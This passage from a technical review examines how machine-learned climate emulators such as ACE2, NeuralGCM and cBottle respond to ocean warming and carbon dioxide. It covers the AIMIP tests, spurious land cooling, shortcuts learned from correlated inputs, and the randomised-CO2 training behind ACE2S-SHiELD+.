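$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + b\,s, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

The weight $a$ represents persistence and $b$ the influence of the sea. The remainder, $c$, pulls the air towards its training average, where $x$ is zero. After many steps the air settles at

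$$x = \frac{b}{b+c}\,s$$

If $c$ is zero, the air eventually warms as much as the sea, and stronger persistence only delays this. But strong persistence leaves little weight for the sea, so even a slight pull towards the average has a large effect. With $a = 0.95$, $b = 0.03$ and $c = 0.02$, the air gains only 60% of the ocean's warming, or 2.4 K out of 4 K. Training would barely correct this. When the air and sea are both 0.5 K warmer than average, the pull causes an error of only 0.01 K per step, while six-hour temperature forecasts are typically off by several tenths of a degree.

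Singh and colleagues consider the pull towards the average as an explanation for the behaviour of ArchesWeather, which predicts the next state directly. They suggest predicting the change from the current state instead, as GraphCast does, but their earlier attempts at this became unstable in long runs. They had expected this pull to dominate and were surprised at how well the model responded to the warmer ocean.

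A referee of Henn and colleagues' paper suspects that the models with little warming trend made less use of sea temperatures in training, which corresponds to a small $b$.

Persistence does not explain two results. The first is that cBottle-1.3 warmed too little over the ocean, even though it generates each snapshot from the sea temperatures and the date, without the previous state of the air, and so has no persistence. The second is the cooling over land. A weak response to the sea, whatever its cause, would leave the land unwarmed but would not cool it. One untested possibility is that the networks respond to the warmer sea as they would to a change of season. In autumn and early winter the sea is warm compared with the land, so a network could associate that contrast with cold continents.

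The training data clearly matter. Zhang and Merlis point out that ACE2 does simulate more warming over land than over sea if it trains on physics-based simulations of several climates. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) has since compared retrained versions of the emulator with a physics-based model in the 4 K test. Schmidt reports a related idea from a recent workshop, which is to train on simulations with sudden, nearly random changes in ocean temperature. These changes would be physically unrealistic but would break the link between the sea and the air above it, so a network could learn which drives the other.

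### Realistic rain, muted warming

Zhang and Merlis ran models from three of these families, cBottle, ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM, for ten years with present-day sea temperatures and ten years with seas 2 K warmer, and compared them with AM4, a physics-based model. They chose 2 K instead of the usual 4 K to stay closer to the training data. They used the original version of ACE2, which takes carbon dioxide as an input, and held carbon dioxide at the same value in both runs.

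Rainfall was the best result. All the learned models increased global rainfall by about as much as AM4, and the pattern was realistic too. Physical reasoning predicts that the difference between rain $P$ and evaporation $E$ should grow in proportion to the moisture in the air:

$$\delta(P - E) \approx 0.07\,\Delta T\,(P - E)$$

With 2 K of warming, a region where rain exceeds evaporation by 3 mm a day would see that surplus grow by about 0.4 mm a day, and a region with a 3 mm deficit would see the deficit grow by as much. ACE2 and NeuralGCM, the two learned models with evaporation data, both reproduced this pattern of wet regions getting wetter and dry regions drier. They also expanded the dry subtropical zones towards the poles, as AM4 did.

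Zhang and Merlis suggest that the models could learn this from today's weather, which already includes warm, moist air and cool, dry air. In the present tropics, little rain falls until a column of air holds about 50 mm of water, and then rainfall increases steeply. This threshold should rise in a warmer climate. It did in all three models, but only NeuralGCM's rise was similar to AM4's, about 10 mm. The learned models also underestimated the increase in rain from the moistest air. A threshold that is too low gives too much rain, so the two errors partly cancelled, and the models are somewhat less accurate than their good global total suggests.

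Tropical rainfall on the wettest day in a thousand increased by 4.6% per kelvin in AM4, 4.5% in cBottle, 3.8% in NeuralGCM and 3.1% in ACE2.

The temperature responses were less realistic. cBottle warmed the land too little, and ACE2 warmed some land regions and cooled others. NeuralGCM captured the extra warming over land and, like AM4, warmed the tropical air most at high altitude, where rising moist air releases its heat. cBottle and ACE2 showed little of this extra warming at high altitude. Their winds also changed in ways unrelated to the temperature changes, whereas NeuralGCM computes large-scale motion from physical equations that link wind and temperature.

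But NeuralGCM wrongly cooled the stratosphere considerably. AM4 did not, because stratospheric cooling comes mainly from carbon dioxide, which did not change in these simulations. In the training data, warmer seas and a colder stratosphere went together, so NeuralGCM may have learned to predict one from the other.

NeuralGCM became unstable over the warmed version of the ocean data used for ACE2, so Zhang and Merlis gave it different sea temperatures. The version that predicts rain also drifted and eventually broke down on three kinds of NVIDIA processor, so they moved the runs to Google's chips. NeuralGCM's results therefore come from a slightly different experiment than ACE2's.

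The emulators did worst on radiation. A planet with warmer seas should radiate more heat to space, and all the models with radiation data did, but the increase was smaller in cBottle and ACE2 than in AM4. Part of ACE2's shortfall follows from its weak surface warming. cBottle also reflected much less sunlight nearly everywhere outside the deep tropics, and the extra sunlight it absorbed exceeded the extra heat it radiated. Its $\lambda$ was therefore positive, so it would warm without limit if connected to an ocean that could respond.

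When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the ocean, cBottle's radiation became stable again. The training data contain similar patches, because El Niño and similar events warm parts of the ocean by 2 K or more. But the ocean surface as a whole warmed by only about half a degree between 1979 and 2014, so the data contain nothing close to 2 K of warming across the whole ocean.

### No observed truth

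Nobody has observed a uniformly warmer ocean, so there are no measurements to check the results against. The scenario is also unrealistic, because real oceans warm unevenly and seas 4 K warmer would not keep today's ice. Henn and colleagues warn in their protocol that models trained only on ERA5 can be expected to show large errors or instability, and that a model's results under these conditions may not reflect its usefulness near today's climate. In the project's announcement, Henn calls the test a "shock" and argues that generalising may matter less for other uses, such as estimating climate risks within the training period.

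The reference is also narrow, with a single CM4 run, and only at 4 K. Zhang and Merlis's AM4 is the atmospheric part of CM4, so the two studies rely on essentially the same reference model. An anonymous referee's report, *Reviewer Comments on "AIMIP Phase 1"*, posted in August 2026, recommends treating CM4 as context instead of a benchmark for physics-based models in general. How much this matters depends on the quantity. Physics-based models differ greatly in their clouds, so a learned model that reflects slightly more or less sunlight than CM4 may not be wrong. But physics-based models agree that land warms more than sea, for reasons scientists understand, so a learned model whose continents cool fails by any of their standards.

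The same referee recommended major revisions partly because the eight models did not all undergo the same experiment. The referee asked Henn and colleagues to document how much warming each network received and to separate the effect of these experimental choices from real failures to generalise. The referee also noted that DLESyM's training data ran to June 2016, eighteen months into the held-out decade. The other referee, writing in October, considered the paper ready to publish.

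The warning that the test is extreme applies less to the models that did worst, because they also made errors under milder warming. ACE2 cooled parts of the land even when the ocean was only 2 K warmer. Baxter and colleagues report that over the real, slightly warmer ocean of 2015 to 2024, ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 simulated land that was on average 0.85 to 1.1 K too cold.

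## Matching the observed warming for the wrong reason

Unlike a uniform warming test, a simulation of the past can be checked against observations. Baxter and colleagues compared the AIMIP emulators' trends for 1981 to 2014 with those in ERA5 and in physics-based models that also used observed ocean conditions. When a physics-based model matches the observed warming, the match is fairly good evidence for the model, because its equations do not contain the temperature record. A learned model has trained on that record, so it can match the warming without having learned what caused it.

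### Land warming that was already in the training data

The table gives the warming over land outside Antarctica during those 34 years. The ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the individual simulations.

| Source | Land warming, 1981–2014 |
|---|---|
| ERA5 | 0.96 K |
| Physics-based models | 0.63 to 1.06 K |
| AIMIP emulators | −0.28 to 1.18 K |
| AIMIP emulators without MD-1.5 | 0.26 to 1.24 K |

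The emulators' range is more than three times as wide as that of the physics-based models, even though all the emulators trained on nearly the same years of the same data. MD-1.5 cooled the land slightly and ACE2.1-ERA5 barely warmed it, while both versions of NeuralGCM followed ERA5 closely.

Training does not directly reward a model for getting the trend right. A warming of 0.96 K over 34 years is about 0.00002 K per six-hour step, roughly one ten-thousandth of a typical six-hour forecast error. A network can therefore miss the trend completely and still score almost perfectly in training.

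Some of the good matches also look worse on closer inspection. Land temperatures in the ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen simulations jumped at some point between 1981 and 1994, with the jump starting in the stratosphere. When Baxter and colleagues allowed for the jumps, the ratio of land warming to ocean warming fell by 34% in ArchesWeather and 19% in ArchesWeatherGen. The average land temperature in cBottle-1.3 had an error of only −0.04 K in its training years but was 0.85 K too cold from 2015 to 2024.

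### Carbon dioxide as a clock

The ocean and the carbon dioxide concentration have risen together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose that land warming $L$ depends on ocean warming $S$ and on the rise in carbon dioxide $C$:

$$L = \alpha S + \beta C$$

If $S$ and $C$ are both scaled to go from 0 to 1 over the record and they rise in step, a total warming of 0.9 K implies only that $\alpha + \beta = 0.9$. The table shows three ways to split the total that fit the past equally well but give different results for everything else.

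| Split of the warming | Past | Ocean warms as much again, gas unchanged | Gas rises as much again, ocean unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 K from the ocean, 0.3 K from the gas | 0.9 K | 0.6 K | 0.3 K |
| All from the gas | 0.9 K | 0 | 0.9 K |
| All from the ocean | 0.9 K | 0.9 K | 0 |

The real record is less ambiguous, because El Niño warms and cools the ocean from year to year while annual carbon dioxide rises smoothly. But that smooth rise also lets a network infer the date from the carbon dioxide level and learn how warm the world was at that time. Henn and colleagues left carbon dioxide out of AIMIP because of this problem.

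To find out which split an emulator had learned, Baxter and colleagues tested the original ACE2-ERA5, which does receive carbon dioxide as an input. In 37 runs with the observed ocean and the observed rise in carbon dioxide, its land warmed realistically. They then repeated the runs with the same ocean but with carbon dioxide fixed at its average over the training years, and the warming of the land and the tropical upper air disappeared.

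In a similar test of physics-based models, modellers held greenhouse gases and other outside influences at pre-industrial levels and let only the ocean change. The models still produced about two-thirds of their land warming, 0.60 K instead of 0.90 K. Most of the warming reaches the continents through the ocean, because the warmer sea heats and moistens the air that blows over land. ACE2-ERA5 is therefore close to the second row of the table, and physics-based models are close to the first.

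The fixed-gas test combines a warm ocean with the carbon dioxide of earlier decades, which the emulator never saw in training, so its weak land warming could be an error caused by the unfamiliar combination. However, ACE2.1-ERA5, which was trained without carbon dioxide and so avoids this problem, also barely warmed the land. Together, the results suggest that this family of emulators has trouble learning from ERA5 how a warmer ocean warms the continents.

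The shortcut does not affect everything the model simulates. In summer, a wave-like pattern in the winds over the North Atlantic and Europe has strengthened since 1981. When carbon dioxide was held fixed, ACE2-ERA5 kept 31% of its trend in one measure of this pattern and 68% in another, close to the 31% and 69% that physics-based models kept.

A model that relies on the shortcut may do well in scenarios where carbon dioxide and ocean temperature rise together, but it would fail if the two diverged. For example, if emissions stopped, carbon dioxide would slowly fall while the ocean stayed warm, and a model like ACE2-ERA5 could wrongly cool the land. Beucler and colleagues therefore make it a minimum requirement that users can vary each outside influence independently. Clark (2026) reports that earlier versions of ACE respond unphysically to large changes in either sea temperature or carbon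 dioxide alone. The next section describes new training simulations designed to fix this.

### Cooling without a cause

Removing carbon dioxide from the inputs prevents the shortcut but creates the opposite error. The training data still contain the effects of the gas, and a network can fit them to whatever input rose at the same time, which in AIMIP is sea temperature. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Henn and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in their protocol.

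The clearest sign is in the stratosphere, which has cooled mainly because of rising carbon dioxide and the loss of ozone. The AIMIP models received neither as an input, yet most of them simulated cooling in the lower stratosphere between 1981 and 2014, as in ERA5. Warmer seas do not cause that much cooling, so the models probably learned the same link between warm seas and a cold stratosphere that may have misled NeuralGCM in the uniform warming test.

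ACE2.1-ERA5 had almost no trend in the stratosphere, which is the more physically consistent result for a model without these inputs. This counts only slightly in its favour, because the model produced hardly any surface warming either.

An emulator can also reproduce the historical record itself. The winds high above the equator switch between easterly and westerly roughly every 14 months, in a cycle called the quasi-biennial oscillation. The atmosphere generates this cycle internally, so its timing should not be predictable from sea temperatures. cBottle-1.3 nevertheless matched ERA5's cycle from 1980 to 2014 with a correlation of 0.98 in every simulation, but from 2015 to 2024 the correlation was −0.1.

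cBottle-1.3 has no memory of earlier winds, so Baxter and colleagues conclude that it retrieved the stratosphere of the training years from the pattern of sea temperatures. The map of sea temperatures for a given month is unique, like a fingerprint, so a network can learn which winds went with it. No such match exists for a new month. Land temperature fared better because the ocean really does influence it. Apart from the trend, cBottle-1.3's year-to-year changes over land matched ERA5 slightly better after 2014 than before.

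The southern hemisphere jet stream raises a similar problem. It has moved towards the pole in summer, and scientists link this shift to a growing temperature contrast between the subtropics and Antarctica about 10 km up. ArchesWeatherGen and ACE2.1-ERA5 simulated the shift without the growing contrast. Either they shifted the jet for another reason, or they learned the change in the winds separately from the change in temperature.

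### Hiding inputs during training

In October 2026, Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues at Ai2 tried to make their emulator depend more on the ocean. In *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, they made two changes to ACE2S, a version of ACE2 that can produce many different simulations from the same inputs. They trained it on ERA5 for 1979 to 2008 without carbon dioxide.

The first change hides inputs at random. Before each training step, the program picks a number from 0 to 20 and replaces that many of the model's 44 inputs with their long-term averages. The network receives a list of the missing inputs and still has to predict every variable. When the current air temperature is hidden, the network has to predict the next air temperature from the sea surface and other variables, which addresses the persistence problem that Schmidt described.

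The second change is to subtract the world's average surface temperature from every temperature field, have the network predict the remaining pattern, and then add the average back. The network also receives the average as a separate input. A warmer world is then represented as a familiar pattern plus one unfamiliar number, which should be easier to handle than a map of unfamiliar temperatures.

Yermakov and colleagues tested every combination of the two changes on a 1° grid and a coarser 4° grid. The table shows errors in yearly global near-surface temperature for 2015 to 2024, a period the models had not trained on. RMSE is in kelvin and trend error in kelvin per decade.

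| Training method | RMSE, 1° | Trend error, 1° | RMSE, 4° | Trend error, 4° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.51 | −0.34 |
| Hidden inputs only | 0.51 | −0.24 | 0.48 | −0.27 |
| Average removed only | 0.40 | −0.28 | 0.26 | −0.23 |
| Both (M-ACE2S) | 0.27 | −0.18 | 0.17 | −0.20 |

M-ACE2S, the version with both changes, had the smallest errors on both grids. The researchers mainly compare the last two rows, where hiding inputs cuts the 1° RMSE from 0.40 K to 0.27 K. Standard training already reaches 0.30 K on that grid, so the improvement over it is much smaller. The 1° figures also come from a single training run per method, and results vary by chance between runs. The 4° figures are more reliable because each is the mean of five runs. They suggest that removing the average accounted for most of the improvement.

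The warming is still too weak. The Earth's surface has warmed by about 0.2 K per decade since the 1970s, and faster in the last ten years, so a trend error of −0.18 K per decade means that M-ACE2S missed a large part of the warming. Hiding inputs also brought temperature closer to ERA5 but moved moisture, which should follow temperature, further away. The RMSE of the total water vapour in the air rose from 0.54 to 0.73 kg per square metre. A model that runs 0.27 K too cold should be somewhat too dry, but by the Clausius–Clapeyron relation the cold bias explains only about 0.5 kg per square metre of the average shortfall of 0.70.

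### Warming one patch of sea at a time

Researchers can separate causes that changed together in the historical record by changing one thing in a model and measuring the response. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, did this with ACE2-ERA5. They divided the ocean into 109 overlapping patches, warmed one patch by up to 2 K, and left the rest of the ocean and the carbon dioxide unchanged. They ran the model for 12 simulated years, discarded the first two, and measured how much the planet's energy balance had changed. They then repeated the run with the patch cooled instead of warmed. Doing this for every patch took 2,616 simulated years.

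The result is a map of how strongly the global energy balance responds to warming at each place. If $G_j$ is the response per degree at place $j$, $a_j$ its share of the ice-free ocean and $T_j$ its warming, the total response to any pattern of warming is approximately

$$R \approx \sum_j a_j\, G_j\, T_j$$

A negative $R$, like a negative $\lambda$, limits the warming.

Theory predicts that $G$ is negative in the western Pacific and positive in the eastern Pacific. Warm water in the west feeds tall thunderstorms that heat the upper air across the tropics. This warmer upper air helps low clouds form over the cooler eastern Pacific, and the clouds reflect sunlight. Warming the eastern Pacific itself breaks up the low clouds there, so more sunlight gets in.

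ACE2-ERA5 passed this test. Its map had the expected signs and resembled the average map from five physics-based models, although its local responses were weaker. Carbon dioxide did not change during the experiment, so the model could not have relied on it. ACE2-ERA5 therefore learned some of how the atmosphere responds to the ocean, even though its land warming disappears when carbon dioxide is fixed. As with cBottle, it may have learned this because El Niño gives the training data many examples of regional warming.

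Van Loon and colleagues applied the formula to observed sea temperatures since 1870. $R$ should become more negative as the world warms, because a warmer planet sends more energy to space, but in ACE2-ERA5's reconstruction it did not. When they ran the model directly with historical sea temperatures, it also failed to reproduce ERA5's year-to-year changes in the energy balance, even for years in its training data. They suspect that emulators need to conserve energy to get this right, and ACE2-ERA5 conserves moisture but not energy.

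Part of the shortfall may come from the method or the data. The reconstruction looked more realistic when it used only warm patches of 4 K. The physics-based models' reconstructions also depend on whether the patches are warm or cold. ERA5 itself lacks the observed trend in the energy balance, so a model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would also get the trend wrong.

Another emulator in the study, ACE-FV3, was trained on output from a physics-based weather model and showed the opposite pattern. Its map was noisy, with the wrong sign in parts of the eastern Pacific, but its reconstruction of the historical $R$ was similar to those of the physics-based models, probably because its errors cancelled. Judged only by the global total, the emulator with the worse map would have looked better.

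### Where learned models come closer to the record

Physics-based models simulate nearly twice the observed recent warming of the tropical upper air, probably because of how their parameterisations represent thunderstorms. Two learned models, ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM, did much better in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator* (Rucker, Baxter and colleagues, 2025), where ERA5's trend fell within the central 90% of each model's 37 simulations. ACE2-ERA5 also best matched the warming at different heights over the northern middle latitudes.

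The fixed-gas test weakens this result for ACE2-ERA5, since the model's tropical warming disappeared when carbon dioxide was held fixed. NeuralGCM has no carbon dioxide input, so its success is more convincing. But the two versions of NeuralGCM trained under AIMIP's rules warmed the tropical upper air more strongly, much as the physics-based models do. NeuralGCM's success therefore seems to depend on details of its training.

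Results for particular regions were mixed. Rucker and colleagues looked at the temperature of each year's hottest day and the moisture in the air of dry regions.

| Trend, 1981–2014 | Physics-based models | ACE2-ERA5 | NeuralGCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day, Western Europe | Captured | Captured | Captured |
| Hottest day, US Midwest | Too strong | Missed | Captured |
| Hottest day, US Southwest | Captured | Too weak | Too weak |
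| Drying, US Southwest | Missed | Missed, but closest | Missed |
| Drying, southern South America | Missed | Captured | Missed |

All three kinds of model captured the Arctic's extra warming, but the researchers had supplied them with the observed retreat of the sea ice, which helps cause that warming. The two learned models have no inputs for soil moisture, and Rucker and colleagues suggest this is a reason they have trouble with heat and drying over land.

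Learned models can also miss a trend that was in their training data. In ERA5, the summer wind pattern over Europe strengthened more than in any simulation in Baxter and colleagues' comparison, whether from a learned or a physics-based model. The learned models got the pattern's position roughly right but made it too weak, perhaps because they minimise errors over the whole globe, so a trend in one region counts for little.

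In other cases, missing the trend may be the better result. In ERA5, moisture about 1.5 km above the tropical oceans falls until the late 1990s and then recovers. Other reanalyses do not show this drying, so it may be an artefact of changes in the observations. Most emulators did not reproduce it, which would count as an error if they were scored against ERA5 alone.

### Too little spread and too much

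Projections of climate risk need a realistic range of outcomes as well as a correct average. The spread in past temperature and moisture trends was two to six times as large among the AIMIP emulators as among physics-based models. For wind trends, the two groups had similar spreads.

*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, November 2026) found the opposite for month-to-month temperatures. The study compared five AIMIP models with five physics-based ones. After removing each model's average climate, it measured how much simulations by the same model differ, which reflects natural variability, and how much the models differ from one another. The table gives the variances of monthly temperature over land, in K².

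| Source of spread | Physics-based | Learned | Learned, ocean 2 K warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between simulations by one model | 2.84 | 2.37 | 2.60 |
| Between models | 2.18 | 0.73 | 1.42 |

The learned models agreed closely with one another in the past climate, probably because they all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5, and that cycle accounts for most of the variation in monthly temperatures. Trends over decades contribute very little to this measure, so the result is compatible with Baxter and colleagues' finding. Close agreement between learned models on ordinary months does not mean they will agree about warming. Their disagreement roughly doubled when the ocean was 2 K warmer.

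Landsberg and colleagues left cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 out of the main comparison because of artefacts, including natural variability that was far too weak. The remaining learned models still produced milder temperature extremes than the physics-based models. Their temperature threshold for the hottest 1% of months over land was more than 1 K lower.

ERA5 temperatures fell in the extreme tails of the learned models' range too often, so that range was too narrow. The physics-based models' range was too wide, by a larger margin. The physics-based models also had larger average errors, from 0.86 K too cold to 2.82 K too warm, while no learned model was off by more than 0.5 K in its training years. The learned models' smaller errors are an advantage for estimating how often a hot month occurs in today's climate, provided users allow for the models' extremes being too mild.

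## Training an emulator on carbon dioxide and ocean warming separately

An emulator trained on ERA5 learns only from a history in which carbon dioxide and ocean temperature rose together. Physics-based models can simulate climates in which they change separately. Ai2 trained its ACE emulators on such simulations from one model, which corrected most of ACE's errors over warmer oceans and under constant carbon dioxide.

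### Using a physics-based model as the truth

Ai2 checked its emulators with perfect-model tests, in which a physics-based model stands in for the real world. The researchers run that model under several sets of conditions, train the emulator on some of the output, and use the rest to check how well the emulator simulates conditions it did not train on.

Most of ACE's tests use SHiELD, a physics-based model from a NOAA laboratory. It is a development version of the US government's weather forecasting model, and Ai2 runs it on a grid of about 100 km.

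Even a flawless emulator would not match SHiELD exactly, because two runs of the same model have different weather. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, estimated this unavoidable error by comparing averages over 5 and 10 years of SHiELD output with the average over 50 years. They then extrapolated with the rule that the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of years, $N$:

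$$\mathrm{RMSE}(N) = \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(1)}{\sqrt{N}}$$

An emulator with an error of this size is as close to SHiELD as another run of SHiELD would be.

Beucler and colleagues point out that the test measures only how closely an emulator copies the physics-based model, which may itself be wrong about the Earth. Failing the test is therefore more informative than passing it. An emulator that simulates a warm climate poorly after training on complete, consistent data from the same model is unlikely to do better when trained on ERA5.

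### Three climates and a simple ocean

ACE2-SOM, the subject of the 2024 study, was Ai2's first attempt to teach an emulator about large changes in carbon dioxide. It combines the ACE2 atmosphere with a slab ocean, a simple physical model that treats the upper ocean as one well-mixed layer of water. The temperature $T_s$ of the layer follows

$$\rho\, C\, h\, \frac{dT_s}{dt} = F + Q$$

Here $\rho$ and $C$ are the density and specific heat of water, $h$ is the depth of the layer, $F$ is the heat entering from the air, and $Q$, which stays fixed, is the heat that ocean currents bring in. ACE2 predicts $F$ every six hours, and the slab uses it to update the sea temperature.

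A layer of ocean 50 m deep needs about 200 million joules per square metre to warm by one degree. Quadrupling carbon dioxide traps roughly 8 watts per square metre, so the layer would warm by about 1.3 K in the first year if all that heat went into the water. As the layer warms, it loses more heat, so the climate takes several years to settle.

Clark and colleagues trained the emulator on 40 years of SHiELD output at each of one, two and four times the 1997 carbon dioxide level of 363 parts per million. In all three cases, SHiELD's ocean and air had already reached equilibrium with the carbon dioxide.

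They then tested it at three times the 1997 level. Its simulations did not drift, and its error in average surface temperature was 74% smaller than that of a version of SHiELD with a 400 km grid. The heaviest daily rain increased by about 6% per kelvin of warming, as in SHiELD. This tested interpolation, because the new climate lay between two in the training data.

Next, the team raised carbon dioxide by 2% a year for 70 years, which quadruples it. The emulator's surface temperature and rainfall followed SHiELD's, but its stratospheric temperature and moisture jumped suddenly. The training data contained only three levels of carbon dioxide, and Clark and colleagues suspect that the network had linked each level to a typical stratosphere and switched between them.

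### An atmosphere that warmed in three months

The hardest test was a standard climate experiment in which modellers abruptly quadruple carbon dioxide and watch the climate adjust. ACE2-SOM's slab ocean warmed at about the right speed, but the air above it reached the temperature and moisture of the final climate within about 90 days, and the stratosphere did so in less than 15 days.

Energy conservation rules this out. The energy stored in the atmosphere, $E$, can change only by the difference between what enters at the top and what leaves at the bottom:

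$$\frac{dE}{dt} = F_{\text{top}} - F_{\text{surface}}$$

In those 90 days the air gained almost 10 kg of water per square metre. Evaporating that much water takes 25 million joules, an average of about 3 watts per square metre, and warming the air takes additional energy. The energy flows that ACE2-SOM predicted at the top and bottom of the atmosphere did not supply this energy.

ACE2 adjusts its rainfall at every step to balance the global water budget. This correction was meant to keep the emulator physically consistent, but it made the rainfall worse. Moisture was building up much faster than evaporation could explain, so the correction cut rainfall. Global rainfall fell by almost 1 mm a day, about ten times the drop in SHiELD.

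The ocean warmed realistically partly by luck, because large errors in the heat flows at the sea surface cancelled each other out. For example, the emulated sea radiated 5 to 10 watts per square metre too much. At the sea's temperature, a surface radiates about 5.8 watts per square metre more for each degree of warming, so the sea would have had to be 0.9 to 1.7 K warmer than it was to radiate that much.

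To find the cause, Clark and colleagues froze the state of the air and changed only the carbon dioxide level. Of the six radiation flows they examined, only the heat escaping to space and the heat radiated down to the surface should respond noticeably. ACE2-SOM got both roughly right, but it also changed flows that carbon dioxide does not directly affect, such as the heat radiated up from the surface. In its training data, more carbon dioxide always came with a warmer surface, so the network had learned to associate the gas itself with the effects of warming. The emulators trained on observations learned the same kind of shortcut.

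Training on more carbon dioxide levels did not help by itself. Four other versions were trained on SHiELD's run with steadily rising carbon dioxide, which covers almost every level from one to four times that of 1997. They failed the overnight test in the same way, because the ocean in that run warmed as carbon dioxide rose.

### Redrawing carbon dioxide every 30 days

In July 2026, Clark and colleagues published a solution. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, with the same ocean warming in every run. All sea temperatures rose together by 1 K a year above a normal seasonal cycle, to 5 K by the end. Every 30 days they drew a new carbon dioxide level $X$ at random:

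$$X = 2^{\,n} X_0, \qquad n \text{ drawn evenly between } -2 \text{ and } 2$$

The central value $X_0$ was one, two or four times the 1997 carbon dioxide level, with three runs for each. Carbon dioxide could range from a quarter of the 1997 level, about 90 parts per million, to 16 times the 1997 level, about 5,800 parts per million.

No real climate behaves like this, but each part of the design has a purpose. Every doubling of carbon dioxide traps roughly the same amount of extra heat, so choosing the exponent at random covers the range of heating evenly. The stratosphere gets most of the way to its new temperature in about a week, so 30 days is long enough for it to settle almost completely. Carbon dioxide is drawn independently of the state of the ocean, so a network that uses it to guess sea temperature will often be wrong.

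At the speed reported in the 2024 study, SHiELD would produce the 45 years of extra data in about four days, which is little computing time by the standards of climate modelling. The new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, also trained on less data than its predecessors. ACE2-SHiELD, in the table below, is a version of ACE2 trained on SHiELD simulations over the observed ocean.

| Years of SHiELD output used in training | ACE2-SHiELD | ACE2-SOM | ACE2S-SHiELD+ |
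|---|---|---|---|
| Observed ocean and carbon dioxide | About 132 | 0 | 30 |
| Climates in balance at 1, 2 and 4 times the 1997 level | 0 | 120 | 30 |
| Random carbon dioxide | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | About 132 | 120 | 90 |

The new emulator was about as accurate as ACE2-SHiELD on the historical climate and as ACE2-SOM at three times the 1997 carbon dioxide level. It did much better when ocean temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently. In a run with observed ocean temperatures but carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, ACE2-SHiELD simulated only about 0.3 K of global warming between 1980 and 2020, far less than SHiELD, while the new emulator followed SHiELD closely.

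In the test with 4 K of uniform ocean warming, ACE2-SHiELD cooled the land. ACE2S-SHiELD+ reproduced SHiELD's map of warming with an RMSE of 0.22 K, and its changes in winds, radiation and extreme rain were also close to SHiELD's.

After an overnight quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the lower atmosphere in ACE2S-SHiELD+ warmed gradually and the stratosphere cooled over about two months, as in SHiELD. In SHiELD, extra carbon dioxide also quickly thins the clouds over the oceans, so the planet reflects less sunlight. The emulator has no cloud variable, but it still predicted the drop in reflected sunlight in the right places. Its map of local rainfall was noisier than SHiELD's.

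### Varied data against an energy constraint

ACE2S-SHiELD+ differs from ACE2-SOM in several ways besides its training data. It has a larger network, produces many possible outcomes instead of one and includes a new constraint that balances the global energy budget. At the end of each six-hour step, the program compares the energy the atmosphere gained, $\Delta E$, with the energy that flowed in, and adds the same temperature correction everywhere:

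$$\delta T = \frac{\Delta t\,(F_{\text{net}} + H_0) - \Delta E}{C_{\text{air}}}$$

$F_{\text{net}}$ is the net flow of energy into the air, $\Delta t$ is the six-hour step and $C_{\text{air}}$ is the energy needed to warm the air above a square metre by one degree. $H_0$ is 1.13 watts per square metre, the imbalance in SHiELD's energy budget under the simplified accounting. The emulator is therefore built to have the same average imbalance as SHiELD.

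Clark and colleagues tested which change mattered by training versions without the random runs, without the energy constraint and without either. When they left out the random runs, they replaced them with an equal number of years from the other two sources to keep the amount of data the same. The table shows how each version responded to the overnight quadrupling.

| Random carbon dioxide runs | Energy constraint | Response of the air |
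|---|---|---|
| No | No | Too fast, though slower than in ACE2-SOM |
| No | Yes | Slower again, but still too fast |
| Yes | No | Close to SHiELD |
| Yes | Yes | Close to SHiELD |

The varied data mattered more than the constraint. The version with the constraint but no random runs had still not reached the right climate after ten years, while the version trained on random runs roughly conserved energy even without the constraint.

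The constraint is weak because the network predicts both sides of the budget. If the network predicts the wrong heat flow at the surface, the correction adjusts the air temperature to match that error. The correction also adds the same amount everywhere, so it cannot fix a regional error. Van Loon and colleagues suspected that emulators need to conserve energy to reproduce changes in the planet's energy balance. These results suggest that conservation alone would not be enough.

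The versions differed less in milder tests. With carbon dioxide fixed at the 1979 level, the version without random runs simulated surface temperature reasonably well, and its weaknesses became clear only in the extreme experiments. Simulating a slightly altered past well is therefore limited evidence that an emulator can simulate a strongly altered climate. The team trained only two networks of each kind, so small differences between the kinds could be due to chance.

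### What the repaired emulator still gets wrong

Clark and colleagues ran ACE2S-SHiELD+ for 1,000 years in each of four steady climates. Three runs stayed stable. In the fourth, the stratospheric winds fluctuated in year 506, the stratosphere lost nearly all its water within a year, and the world then warmed by 1.6 K in about eight years with no outside cause. The removal tests suggest that neither the random runs nor the energy constraint was the main cause, which remains unknown.

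The one failure occurred in almost 4,000 simulated years, but ACE2S-SHiELD+ simulates about 775 years a day on one high-end graphics processor, so it can produce that many years in about five days. Anyone using it to estimate the odds of rare events would have to check for jumps like this one, because a spurious 1.6 K of warming would create many false heat records.

The emulator also cannot simulate melting sea ice. It repeats the same ice cover every year, as SHiELD's runs with a slab ocean do. Melting ice exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight, so leaving this out makes polar warming too weak. The 2024 study cites earlier work in which leaving out this effect over sea and its equivalent over land reduced warming at high latitudes by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Users can change carbon dioxide, but not other greenhouse gases or aerosols.

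On the emulator's download page, *ACE2S-SHiELD+*, Ai2 advises against using any ACE model for operational climate predictions and notes that the emulator inherits SHiELD's errors relative to observations.

The 4 K test also required less extrapolation than it seems to, because the random runs used for training include uniform ocean warming of up to 5 K. Beucler and colleagues give the general rule that training data must span the combinations of conditions in which people will use an emulator. The random runs are a good way to widen that span, but Clark and colleagues have not shown that the emulator works outside it.

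### Calculating the heating instead of learning it

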